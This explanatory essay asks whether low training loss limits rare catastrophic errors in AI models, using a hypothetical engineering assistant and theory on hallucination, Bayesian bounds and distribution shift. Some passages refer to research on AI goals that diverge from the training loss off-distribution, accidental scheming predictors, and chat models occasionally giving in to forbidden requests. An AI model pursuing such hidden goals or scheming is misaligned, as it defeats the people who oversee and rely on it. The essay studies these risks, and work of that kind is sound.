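# Does low training loss on typical cases limit rare catastrophic errors?

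## What does training score, and why might that seem to limit a model's errors?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers run the model on many example cases, score its outputs, and use a training procedure that adjusts the parameters to improve the score. The score is an average, and ordinary cases make up nearly all of it. The most harmful errors may occur in situations that are rare or absent in the training cases. Whether a good average limits those errors depends a good deal on what "limits" means.

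### Loss, and the cases behind it

*Loss* is a number that scores how wrong a model's output is on one case. For an assistant that answers engineering questions, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. (Language models usually have a finer loss, based on the probability the model gave to the word that came next, but it is averaged in the same way.) Suppose the developers train the assistant on ten million requests, and after training it answers 100,000 of them wrongly. Its *training loss*, the average loss over those requests, is then 0.01. Because a model can partly memorise its training cases, the developers also measure its average loss on requests from the same source that they kept out of training. Suppose this *held-out loss* is 0.02.

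After release, the assistant answers a billion requests. At a loss of 0.02, twenty million of its answers are wrong, nearly all of them harmless or easy to correct. But for ten of the billion requests, a wrong answer could lead to disaster. For example, an engineer might ask for the pressure limit of a chemical tank and act on the reply without checking it. A wrong answer there is a *catastrophic error*, one that does very large or irreversible harm. Such requests belong to the *tail* of a distribution, the extreme cases that either seldom occur or have very high loss.

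The *training distribution* is how often each kind of case occurs in training, and the *deployment distribution* is how often each kind occurs in use. A difference between the two is a *distribution shift*.

*Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) sets out the standard theory that connects these quantities. The aim is a small expected loss on a new case. Since developers do not know the distribution of new cases, they minimise the average loss over the training sample instead, which is called *empirical risk minimisation*. The goal is then to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's expected loss is within ε of the best that any model in the candidate set could achieve. (The model's *excess loss* is the gap between its expected loss and that of the best possible predictor, whether or not that predictor is in the set.) The theory assumes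 that the training cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones. Under that assumption, an unrepresentative training sample is possible but improbable.

The guarantee applies only to an expected value. Holland and Tanabe list several things it does not cover, including performance on small classes of cases, performance after a distribution shift, and resilience to rare catastrophic events.

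### The selection argument

There is nevertheless a natural argument that heavy training must leave a model without serious errors. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. A model that is badly wrong about something gives wrong outputs.
2. Wrong outputs raise the loss.
3. Training changes the model so as to remove whatever raises the loss.
4. So a model that has been through a great deal of training cannot be badly wrong.

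Even *AGI Ruin*, a well-known and pessimistic essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts a version of this idea for beliefs. When a system holds a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions." The predictive loss goes up, and gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which makes many small changes that each lower the loss) corrects the fault. The essay also relies heavily on the claim that questions about the environment have close to a single right answer, so a correction made in one place tends to fit with everything else the system predicts.

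That addition matters because it offers a reason why training might limit errors in cases outside the sample. The assistant does not store a separate answer for each possible request. If the same internal machinery handles common questions about pipes and boilers and the rare question about the chemical tank, then ten million ordinary requests have tested that machinery many times, and a gross misunderstanding of pressure would already have shown up. A wide variety of training cases makes the inference stronger. This is the best form of the selection argument. It works even if the dangerous request never occurs in training, provided that the rare case depends on the same machinery as the common ones, which premises 1 to 3 do not establish.

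MIRI does not extend the argument to goals. A system's goal can agree with the loss on every test case and diverge from it elsewhere, so the test cases give no evidence against it. But much the same can happen with a belief. Suppose the assistant has learned a rule for pressure limits that is correct for every common material but wrong for one unusual alloy. If no training request mentions the alloy, the error never leads to a wrong prediction during training.

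A more careful defence gives up the idea that low loss by itself rules out danger. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider a proposed system whose training target is the set of probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would assign, given a starting prior and a fixed dataset. They sort all the predictors that training could produce into "loss bands", groups of predictors with similar loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training has favoured some over others, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Their theorem is then

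probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To use invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. The argument depends mainly on *R* and *C* being small, which is harder to establish than the inequality. Bengio and colleagues argue that small values are plausible more than they prove it. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider require many wrong safety judgements that fit together across many queries, and few predictors would produce such a pattern by accident. They expect *C* to be small because their training procedure never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its outputs. Ordinary assistants do not meet that condition, since developers commonly train them on human approval of their answers.

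Even where its conditions hold, the theorem does not cover the chemical tank example. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. They also measure danger by the probabilities that the dataset supports, and leave open whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise a given hazard. They may well be right that accidental scheming is improbable, but the assistant could still get the alloy wrong.

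### The objection from rare cases

The main reply to the selection argument is that rare failures add very little to expected loss. If the assistant answers all the dangerous requests wrongly, and they make up one request in a hundred million, these failures add 0.00000001. For practical purposes, models with losses of 0.02 and 0.02000001 are tied. A fault that ruins one ordinary answer in a thousand adds 0.001, a hundred thousand times as much. If fixing one fault makes the other worse, training will fix the more common one.

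Usually there is no penalty at all. If one request in a hundred million is dangerous, a training set of ten million requests has about a 90% chance of containing none. The training loss is then the same whatever the assistant would do with such a request, so premise 2 fails for those cases. The held-out loss does not help much, because the held-out cases come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use the same rate to make the point about testing. Their chat model tends to give in to a forbidden request on only one in every hundred million prompts. A test on a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

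Researchers who study rare failures tend to start from this point. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* opens by observing that training for average-case performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events, and it also uses an engineering assistant as its example. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the severe behaviours it measures as rare under ordinary prompts, and so invisible in average-case evaluation, but disproportionately harmful when a prompt triggers them.

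However, the arithmetic shows only that the score does not guarantee good behaviour on rare cases, not that the behaviour there is bad. An assistant that learned sound physics from common requests may handle the chemical tank well, for the reason given earlier. A wrong answer also need not be disastrous. The Alignment Research Center itself holds that catastrophic actions are so complex that an AI system could not stumble into one at random, which is close to the view of Bengio and colleagues. That is persuasive for a doomsday device, the Center's own example, but much less so where the surroundings are already dangerous and one wrong number is enough to cause a disaster.

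### Three things that "bounds" can mean

"Low training loss bounds a model's errors" can mean that it limits how often errors occur, that it limits how large they are, or that either limit still holds in deployment. When people seem to disagree about the selection argument, sometimes one side is defending one of these claims while the other is attacking a different one.

The assistant's loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each correct one, so an expected loss of 0.02 means that it answers 2% of requests wrongly. This is a useful limit on how often it errs across all requests. But it barely limits the error rate within a group that makes up only one in a hundred million requests, and the assistant could answer every request in that group wrongly.

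Limiting the size of errors is harder. The relevant quantity is the *worst-case error*, the largest loss that a model incurs on any case in a stated set. Holland and Tanabe give a small example of how much it can differ from the average loss. In their example, a quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the square of the distance between a fixed guess and the quantity's actual value. A guess of θ has an expected loss of 1 + θ², so the best guess is 0, with an expected loss of 1. But the possible loss has no upper limit for any fixed guess, because the curve gives some probability to values at any distance. Holland and Tanabe conclude that worst-case optimality is sometimes a meaningless thing to ask for. A limit on the worst-case error therefore has to specify which cases it covers.

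If the loss can only be 0 or 1, no error can score more than 1. This limits the loss from each error but not the real-world harm that people fear, since a wrong paint colour and a wrong pressure limit both score 1. A limit on loss limits harm only if the loss reflects how harmful each error is.

The claim about deployment also requires the limit to hold for the cases the model actually receives. Suppose a chemical company adopts the assistant, and the dangerous kind of request rises from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand. A billion requests then contain 100,000 of them instead of ten, although the assistant's parameters and its held-out loss on the old cases have not changed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* reports that estimates of the probability of severe behaviour vary substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model.

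### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a model of learning that treats catastrophes separately from average performance. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. (For the assistant, an episode is one request and one answer.) An oracle, which in practice might be a human quality analyst, labels each transcript it is shown as catastrophic or not. The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real episode, but the oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training against catastrophes can begin before the agent has acted in the world.

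In the online version, the agent learns as it acts, and it fails if a real episode produces even one catastrophic transcript. In the batch version, the agent first receives many training episodes, where catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its later behaviour counts. Both versions measure the probability of catastrophe separately from reward, which in the online version means the total reward assuming no catastrophe occurs.

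Average reward is not enough as the only measure, because reward is capped and a rare catastrophe can barely lower the average. Suppose one assistant has an average reward of 0.980 and causes no catastrophes, while another is slightly more helpful everywhere, averages 0.981, and causes ten catastrophes in a billion episodes. Those ten episodes lower the second assistant's average by at most 0.00000001, so it ranks higher on average reward even though it fails under Christiano's rules.

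The model also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. No policy could meet this standard if the oracle judged outcomes alone, since an environment might produce a disaster regardless of what the agent did. Christiano therefore wants the oracle to label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were ones it could fairly be expected to handle. The learner should then do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. With unlimited queries to the oracle, one could in principle solve the problem by searching every possible environment for a catastrophe, training on each one found with a reward of −1, and repeating until none remained. That search is exponentially large, and adversarial training, in which a second system searches for failures, is an attempt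 to approximate it.

Christiano argues that doing well on average over the training distribution is not enough, because a powerful system that fails badly may do lasting damage before anyone can step in. The system must also avoid failing too badly on new distributions, or even with small probability. This argument is strong in what Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call high-stakes settings, where catastrophic outcomes are possible, but weak in low-stakes ones, where no single action is catastrophic. Including catastrophes in the loss would not meet this requirement. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which builds on Christiano's work, explains that if "acceptable" behaviour, the standard a model should meet on every input, is made part of the loss, it is guaranteed only on average, and that guarantee lapses once the distribution changes.

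Christiano later narrowed his aim to worst-case guarantees against failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every failure caused by incompetence. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also treats honest mistakes as acceptable. That is a reasonable division of labour for research on misaligned goals, but it leaves out the assistant's honest error about the tank, which would do just as much damage.

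Of the three claims, the limit on how often errors occur is hardly in dispute, as long as the cases keep coming from the same source and the limit isn't applied to every small group of cases. The disagreement is over how large the worst errors can be and what still holds in deployment. On both questions, the selection argument depends on the model handling rare cases with the same mechanisms as common ones, which a low training loss does not establish.

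## What does a low average loss guarantee when the cases stay the same?

Suppose for now that the engineering assistant receives the same mix of requests in use as in training. Its average loss then limits its errors, and a short calculation gives the limit.

### From an average to a share of cases

The main tool is *Markov's inequality*. Take any loss that is never negative, and let *m* be its mean. Pick a level *L*, and let *s* be the share of cases on which the loss is at least *L*. Those cases alone contribute at least *s* × *L* to the mean, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. So *s* × *L* ≤ *m*, which gives

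share of cases with loss at least *L* ≤ *m* / *L*.

This holds for any model, training method and distribution. It covers new cases only if *m* is the expected loss, not the training loss.

If the mean loss is 0.001, one-twentieth of the assistant's 0.02, and the loss on any case is capped at 1, then at most one case in a thousand can have a loss of 1. A billion uses could therefore include up to a million such errors, and any of them might be the wrong answer about the chemical tank.

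Now suppose the developers assign a loss of 1,000 to each catastrophe and still find a mean of 0.001. Then at most one use in a million can be a catastrophe, or a thousand in a billion. This limit is a thousand times tighter because a model must be much better to reach the same mean on the new scale. If all million errors in the capped example were catastrophes, the mean on this scale would be 1. A thousand catastrophes may still be far too many. To lower the limit to one in a billion uses, the developers would have to assign a loss of a million to each catastrophe and still find a mean of 0.001. Whether training can lower such a loss is a separate problem.

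No tighter bound is possible without further information, because a model whose entire loss comes from catastrophes reaches this one exactly. The bound is also very weak for small groups of cases. The error rate within a group is at most the mean loss divided by the group's share of all cases, so a mean loss of 0.001 allows an error rate of up to 10% in a group that makes up 1% of requests. If one request in a hundred million is dangerous, guaranteeing that the assistant answers 99% of the dangerous requests correctly would require an overall error rate of at most one in ten billion.

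Where a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, would prefer a limit on the worst-case error across every case the distribution can produce. Developers can estimate an average error by sampling, but finding the maximum requires searching the whole input space. Uesato and colleagues instead search for the most damaging small change to a known case. Even this narrower search can easily miss the worst change. One defence for image classifiers kept 75% accuracy under the attack its developers had used, but 0% under a stronger one.

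### The log loss of language models

During pretraining, the first stage of their training, language models learn to assign probabilities to text. The loss on each case, called the *log loss*, is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next, measured in *nats*. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69 nats, and one in a million gives 13.8 nats. Because log loss has no upper limit, it might control gross errors better than a simple count of errors does.

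It does give a limit of its own. Fix a context, such as a question, and take the correct distribution of answers, meaning the frequencies with which different answers follow that question in the source. Call an answer impossible if the correct distribution never produces it, and let *e* be the total probability that the model gives to impossible answers. Now build a repaired model that takes this probability away and shares it among the possible answers in proportion, by dividing each of their probabilities by 1 − *e*. Only possible answers ever occur, so the repair lowers the loss by exactly −ln(1 − *e*) every time. The repaired model cannot beat the best possible predictor. The original model's excess loss was therefore at least −ln(1 − *e*), which is never less than *e*. Averaging over contexts gives

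mean probability of impossible outputs ≤ excess loss in nats.

An excess loss of 0.01 nats thus allows a model to produce outputs that never occur under the correct distribution up to 1% of the time. A model can reach this limit by following the correct distribution 99% of the time and writing a disastrous instruction the other 1%, which gives an excess loss of about 0.01 nats.

The guarantee also depends on whether the loss is measured per token or per answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the log loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens (words or pieces of words). An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token answer, and a model with an excess of 1 nat can still give impossible answers with a probability of up to 63%.

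A harmful answer can also have some probability under the correct distribution. If engineers sometimes publish a wrong pressure limit, the best predictor repeats it as often as they do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list such copied mistakes among the causes of language models' errors. Even though the loss on a single case has no upper limit, errors in rare contexts barely change the average. If the assistant gave the right answer about the tank only a one-in-a-million chance, its loss would be 13.8 nats on each dangerous request. With one such request in 100 million, this would add about 0.00000014 nats to its mean loss.

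### How precisely the average can be measured

The log-loss limit depends on the excess loss, but developers measure the total loss, which includes the part no predictor could avoid. If a model has a held-out loss of 2.00 nats per token, its excess is 0.01 if the best possible predictor would score 1.99, and 0.20 if that predictor would score 1.80. Nobody knows the best possible score for human writing. Comparing a model with a better one shows that the first model's excess is at least the difference between their losses, but no comparison between models can show that an excess is small.

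With a simple error rate, the best possible score is often known to be zero, and the difficulty is sampling noise. For a true error rate *r* and *n* independent test cases, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). At a rate of 1%, a test of 100,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Noticing from the average alone that the assistant fails on every request in a group that makes up one in ten million requires a standard error of roughly one in ten million, which takes about 10¹² cases. For the dangerous requests, which make up one in a hundred million, it would take about 10¹⁴ cases, which is 100,000 times the billion requests that the assistant answers after release.

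Developers who can identify the dangerous group would test it directly, and they would need far fewer cases to draw a conclusion from a run of tests with no failures. The large numbers apply to weaknesses that nobody has thought to look for.

Assigning a larger loss to catastrophes makes the estimate of the average noisier. If catastrophes happen once in a million uses and each has a loss of 1,000, they add 0.001 to the mean, but the loss on a single case has a standard deviation of about 1. Measuring that 0.001 to within 10% takes about a hundred million cases. A test of 100,000 cases would contain no catastrophe about nine times in ten, and would then estimate their contribution as zero. Uesato and colleagues warn that with an unbounded loss the variance of the estimate can be arbitrarily large. Holland and Tanabe mention estimators that are much more reliable than the plain average when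 high confidence is needed, but no estimator can count a catastrophe that the sample does not contain.

### How much the sample has missed

Even when the distribution stays fixed, ten million requests will not include every kind. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next case is of a kind not in the sample. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this probability as the share of the sample made up of kinds that appear exactly once. Suppose the developers sort the requests by material, and 300,000 of the ten million concern a material that no other request mentions. Then about 3% of future requests will concern a material that is not in the training requests.

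To see why, we can remove one request from the sample and check whether its material appears among the rest. It is missing exactly when the full sample contained it once. If we repeat this for every request, the share of requests whose material is missing equals the share whose material appears once in the full sample. The next request is in almost the same position as the removed one, because all requests are independent draws from one source.

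For any distribution, the estimate's error is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/*n*) with probability at least 1 − δ, by a bound that Kalai and Vempala use. For ten million requests and 99% confidence, that is about 0.23 percentage points, which is precise enough for a missing mass of 3% but useless for a missing mass of one in a hundred million. The estimate also depends on how finely the developers sort requests into kinds. If every different wording counts as its own kind, nearly every request is new. More data does not always remove the problem quickly. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and a great many are rare, a constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once even as the dataset grows.

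The assistant can handle a new kind of request correctly if it has learned a rule that covers it. It is likely to make an error when no rule connects the new case to the old ones.

### Facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala prove a result for this situation about *hallucination*, in which a language model produces a plausible but false statement. They consider only hallucinations about arbitrary facts, whose truth the rest of the training data does not reveal, such as who ate which sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They exclude facts like 17 being less than 252,395, because a model can learn the rule. Their assumptions favor the model. The training documents are drawn independently, each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods, and the model is not prompted with misleading questions.

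The theorem applies to the extent that the model is *calibrated*. Among the statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability, the average probability in the source is the same. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose 20% of the lunch reports in the training data state a fact that appears there only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the lunch reports in the source state facts that the training data lacks.
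2. A calibrated model must give at least about that much probability to statements it has not seen.
3. False statements about lunch vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing in the data tells the unseen true ones from the false.
4. So almost all of that 20% goes to false statements.

In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*.

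Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They use birthdays as an example, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a billion examples, 20% of which are birthdays that appear only once, their theorem gives an error rate of at least 18.9%. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be about 20% at most, so the share of examples seen only once very nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can have.

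Under the log-loss limit, an error rate of 18.9% requires an excess loss of at least 0.21 nats per answer, so a calibrated model cannot reach 0.01 nats on such questions, however long it trains on the same data.

Training also tends to produce the calibration that the theorem requires, in which the model gives the answers above a certain probability threshold the same total probability as the source does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues consider multiplying all the model's probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so that everything sums to 1. If some factor close to 1 would lower the log loss, training still has an easy improvement to make. Once no such factor helps, the two totals match. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later reinforcement learning. So for arbitrary facts, training for a low average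 loss leads the model to guess, whereas under the selection argument it should remove errors.

The result is narrower than the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* may suggest. A program that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data. Most published articles appear in many places, so they suspect that invented article titles have another cause, such as limited model capacity.

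In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) replace calibration with a simpler condition, which is that the model innovates, meaning it gives some probability to statements outside its training data. Under the basic Kalai–Vempala assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not. A model that only repeats true training statements cannot hallucinate. Without an extra assumption, Kalai and Vempala's limit weakens as the training data grows, so there was still hope that enough data would cure the problem. Das and Srivastava's limit does not depend on the amount of data, but it still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the data, which is reasonable for birthdays but quite wrong for physics.

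Most experimental support comes from small simulations. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, hallucination fell by half in some cases and miscalibration increased, as the theory would predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple statistics of the training data can predict hallucination rates if the model is calibrated well enough. Calibration is hard to check for a large model, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their measure of it is often intractable to compute.

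Whether the theorem applies to the chemical tank's pressure limit depends largely on where the limit comes from. The theorem doesn't apply if the limit follows from the material and wall thickness. If the limit appears only in one manufacturer's manual, it is much like a birthday, and the assistant should admit that it doesn't know it.

Common tests discourage models from admitting they don't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can never score worse than an admission. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so a model gains by guessing only when its confidence exceeds *t*. A threshold of 90% means a deduction of 9 points. If a wrong answer about the tank does a thousand times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be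 about 99.9%. But Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to match every penalty to the real harm, because problems, applications and users vary so much.

### Limits on the total error

For some idealised learners, a much stronger result limits the total excess loss over any number of cases. A Bayesian predictor of this kind starts with a list of hypotheses about how the data arises and gives each a prior weight. It predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. After each outcome, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave that outcome a higher probability.

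Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list with prior weight *w*. Because it is part of the average, the predictor gives every possible sequence of outcomes at least *w* times the sequence's true probability. Taking logarithms,

predictor's total log loss − total log loss of the true hypothesis ≤ ln(1/*w*).

With a prior weight of one in a million, the total excess is at most 13.8 nats, however long the sequence. Over a billion cases, that averages at most about 0.000000014 nats per case. If the predictor draws one output for each case, the log-loss limit implies that the expected number of impossible outputs over the whole run is at most 13.8.

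Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor, from the 1960s, applies the same idea to every computable probability distribution. It gives each distribution a weight of about 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the total excess loss is at most about *K* ln 2. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, notes that the source can change over time, as long as some computable distribution describes the whole sequence. However, no computer can run the predictor exactly. When the source is noisy, even someone who knew the true distribution would make errors. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the universal predictor's additional errors grow only with the square root of the number of unavoidable ones. If a million errors are unavoidable, the additional ones number on the order of a thousand.

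A limit on total errors doesn't determine when they happen. Hutter illustrates this with a simpler learner, which always uses the first hypothesis on its list that fits everything so far. Suppose the list has four hypotheses, which predict that a run of 1s will turn to 0s after 10, 10,000, one billion and two billion steps, in that order, and that the last is correct. The learner makes three errors, at steps 11, 10,001 and 1,000,000,001. This total is within the theoretical limit, but the learner is right almost a billion times in a row before the third error, and nothing in that record warns of it.

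Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, observe that the universal predictor is too general to allow useful statements about its accuracy at a particular moment. By contrast, for independent draws from one simple source, the inaccuracy typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The paper does give a limit on future errors, which is roughly the amount of information about the source that past data does not contain. If the data consists of one complicated picture repeated forever, the old limit on the number of errors is about six million, but after the first picture almost no further error is possible. Past data may contain nothing about a rule that has not yet affected any outcome, such as the one for the unusual alloy, and the errors that the limit allows for that rule are still to come.

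A finite total error is still a stronger guarantee than an error rate that falls to zero. A learner that errs on cases 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making errors, even though its error rate tends to zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies an abstract model in which an algorithm must keep producing valid sentences of an unknown language. It proves that for some collections of languages, an algorithm can succeed only if it is allowed infinitely many errors, although its error rate can be zero.

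A finite total is more reassuring when a disaster requires many errors. By Markov's inequality, a predictor with an expected 13.8 impossible outputs has at most a 1% chance of producing 1,380 or more. This bound is good evidence against harms that need thousands of wrong outputs, such as the coordinated failures that Bengio and colleagues consider, but not against the single wrong answer about the tank. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

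The Bayesian limit also assumes that the predictor keeps learning from true outcomes, which an ordinary neural network does not do if its parameters stay fixed after release. It further assumes that the predictor's outputs do not change what comes next, but an assistant's outputs do when people act on its answers. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses the case where one mistake can completely change what happens next. Its Bayesian imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask its human demonstrator for help. The paper proves a limit on how likely an event can become under the imitator if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. This guarantee depends on the requests for help, so a low average loss alone does not provide it.

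## What happens when the cases met in use differ from the training cases?

All of these limits assume that the mix of requests stays as it was in training. In practice the mix changes, because new customers arrive, the climate warms, or people act on the model's answers. How much of the guarantee still holds depends mainly on whether the new mix contains familiar cases in different proportions or cases that training never included.

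### When familiar cases become more common

Sort all possible requests into kinds. For each kind, let *p* be its share of the training distribution, *q* its share of the deployment distribution, and *l* the assistant's average loss on it. Assume that only the shares change, so that *l* is the same in both places. Then

deployed mean loss = sum of *q* × *l* = sum of (*q*/*p*) × *p* × *l*.

Let *M* be the largest value of *q*/*p* for any kind. Since no loss is negative, replacing every ratio with *M* can only raise the sum, which gives the *change-of-measure bound*:

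deployed mean loss ≤ *M* × mean loss on the training distribution.

The mean on the right is the expected loss, which developers estimate with the held-out loss.

Suppose one in a million training requests is about relief valves, and then a valve manufacturer adopts the assistant and the share rises to one in a hundred. *M* is then 10,000. If the assistant fails on all of these requests and makes no other errors, its training loss is 0.000001 and its deployed loss is 0.01. The deployed loss is exactly 10,000 times the training loss, so *M* and the training loss alone cannot give a tighter bound.

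The bound is often useless at realistic losses. With a ratio of 10,000 and the assistant's held-out loss of 0.02, the bound is 200, but the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The held-out loss would have to be below 0.0001 for the bound to rule anything out.

How finely the developers sort the requests also matters. If all questions about pressure count as one kind, the ratio may stay small, but the questions within that kind may shift towards the hard ones, and then *l* is no longer the same in training and in use. Finer kinds make it safer to assume that *l* is the same, but they raise the largest ratio, and in the extreme some kinds have no training cases.

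### Cases that training never contained

If a kind of request has a training share of zero and a deployment share above zero, *q*/*p* is infinite and the bound places no limit on the deployed loss. A model can fail on every such request without raising its training loss. If these requests make up 5% of use, the failures add 0.05 to the deployed loss even when the training loss is zero, so no multiple of the training loss can bound the deployed loss.

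Theory for modern pretrained models often excludes this situation by assumption. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves guarantees for a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, assuming the pretraining distribution covers every case the test distribution can produce.

A model still gives an answer for cases outside the range of its training data, and the answer may be right. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses this for tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that predict one column of a table from the others. In its analysis, predictions far enough from the training data approach a constant, whatever the input. Accuracy there is the share of new cases for which the constant happens to be correct, and accuracy on familiar data did not determine it in either of two examples. On a dataset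 of forest types, the new cases came from elevations where subalpine species dominate. The constant matched them poorly, so accuracy was low. On a dataset of incomes, the new cases were women, fewer of whom had high incomes, so a constant answer of "low income" was more accurate than the model's ordinary predictions.

### A bound from the models' disagreements

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that can remain useful when some ratios are infinite. It applies to models that give one of two answers. Instead of comparing how common each case is, it compares how often pairs of candidate models disagree. Let *D* be the largest change in that frequency, over all pairs, between the training and deployment distributions. (In the paper, *D* is half of what it calls the HΔH-divergence.) The argument has four steps:

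1. Let *b* be the candidate with the smallest combined error on the two distributions, and call that combined error λ.
2. In deployment, the trained model's error rate is at most *b*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree.
3. That rate of disagreement is at most *D* higher than on the training distribution.
4. On the training distribution, the two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two error rates added together.

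Putting these together gives

deployment error ≤ error on the training distribution + *D* + λ.

In the valve example, *D* is at most about 0.01, because only about 1% of the requests have changed. With a held-out error of 0.02, the bound is 0.03 plus λ, which is much lower than 200. But the bound includes the extra 0.01 because the assistant might fail on every question about valves, and if each such failure has a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the 0.01 becomes 10.

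Developers can estimate *D* without correct answers for the deployed cases by training a classifier to tell those cases from the training cases. This requires the set of candidates to have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), and the estimate has a sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. λ is small only if a single candidate does well on both distributions, which nobody can check without correct answers from deployment. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the condition under which learning from the training cases makes sense.

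Suppose the candidates include two rules for pressure limits that agree on every material in training but disagree on the unusual alloy. If the alloy makes up 30% of deployed requests, *D* is at least 0.30. If every deployed request concerns the alloy, *D* is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Models with equal scores

*D* covers every pair of candidates, including models that no real training run would produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested models that training does produce. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same held-out score but different behaviour elsewhere.

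Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a nearly constant rate, and many combinations of transmission rate and infectious period produce the same growth. These combinations fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance choices. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on about 300 million images. They tested the copies on ordinary images from the ImageNet dataset, digitally degraded versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

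| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's small advantage on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on degraded ones. Still, the differences between copies are much smaller than their shared drop in accuracy. The choice of seed changed accuracy on pixelated images by a few points, whereas the pixelation itself lowered it by 56 points. The main added effect of underspecification is that two models can fail on different cases. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, although their ObjectNet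 accuracies were nearly the same.

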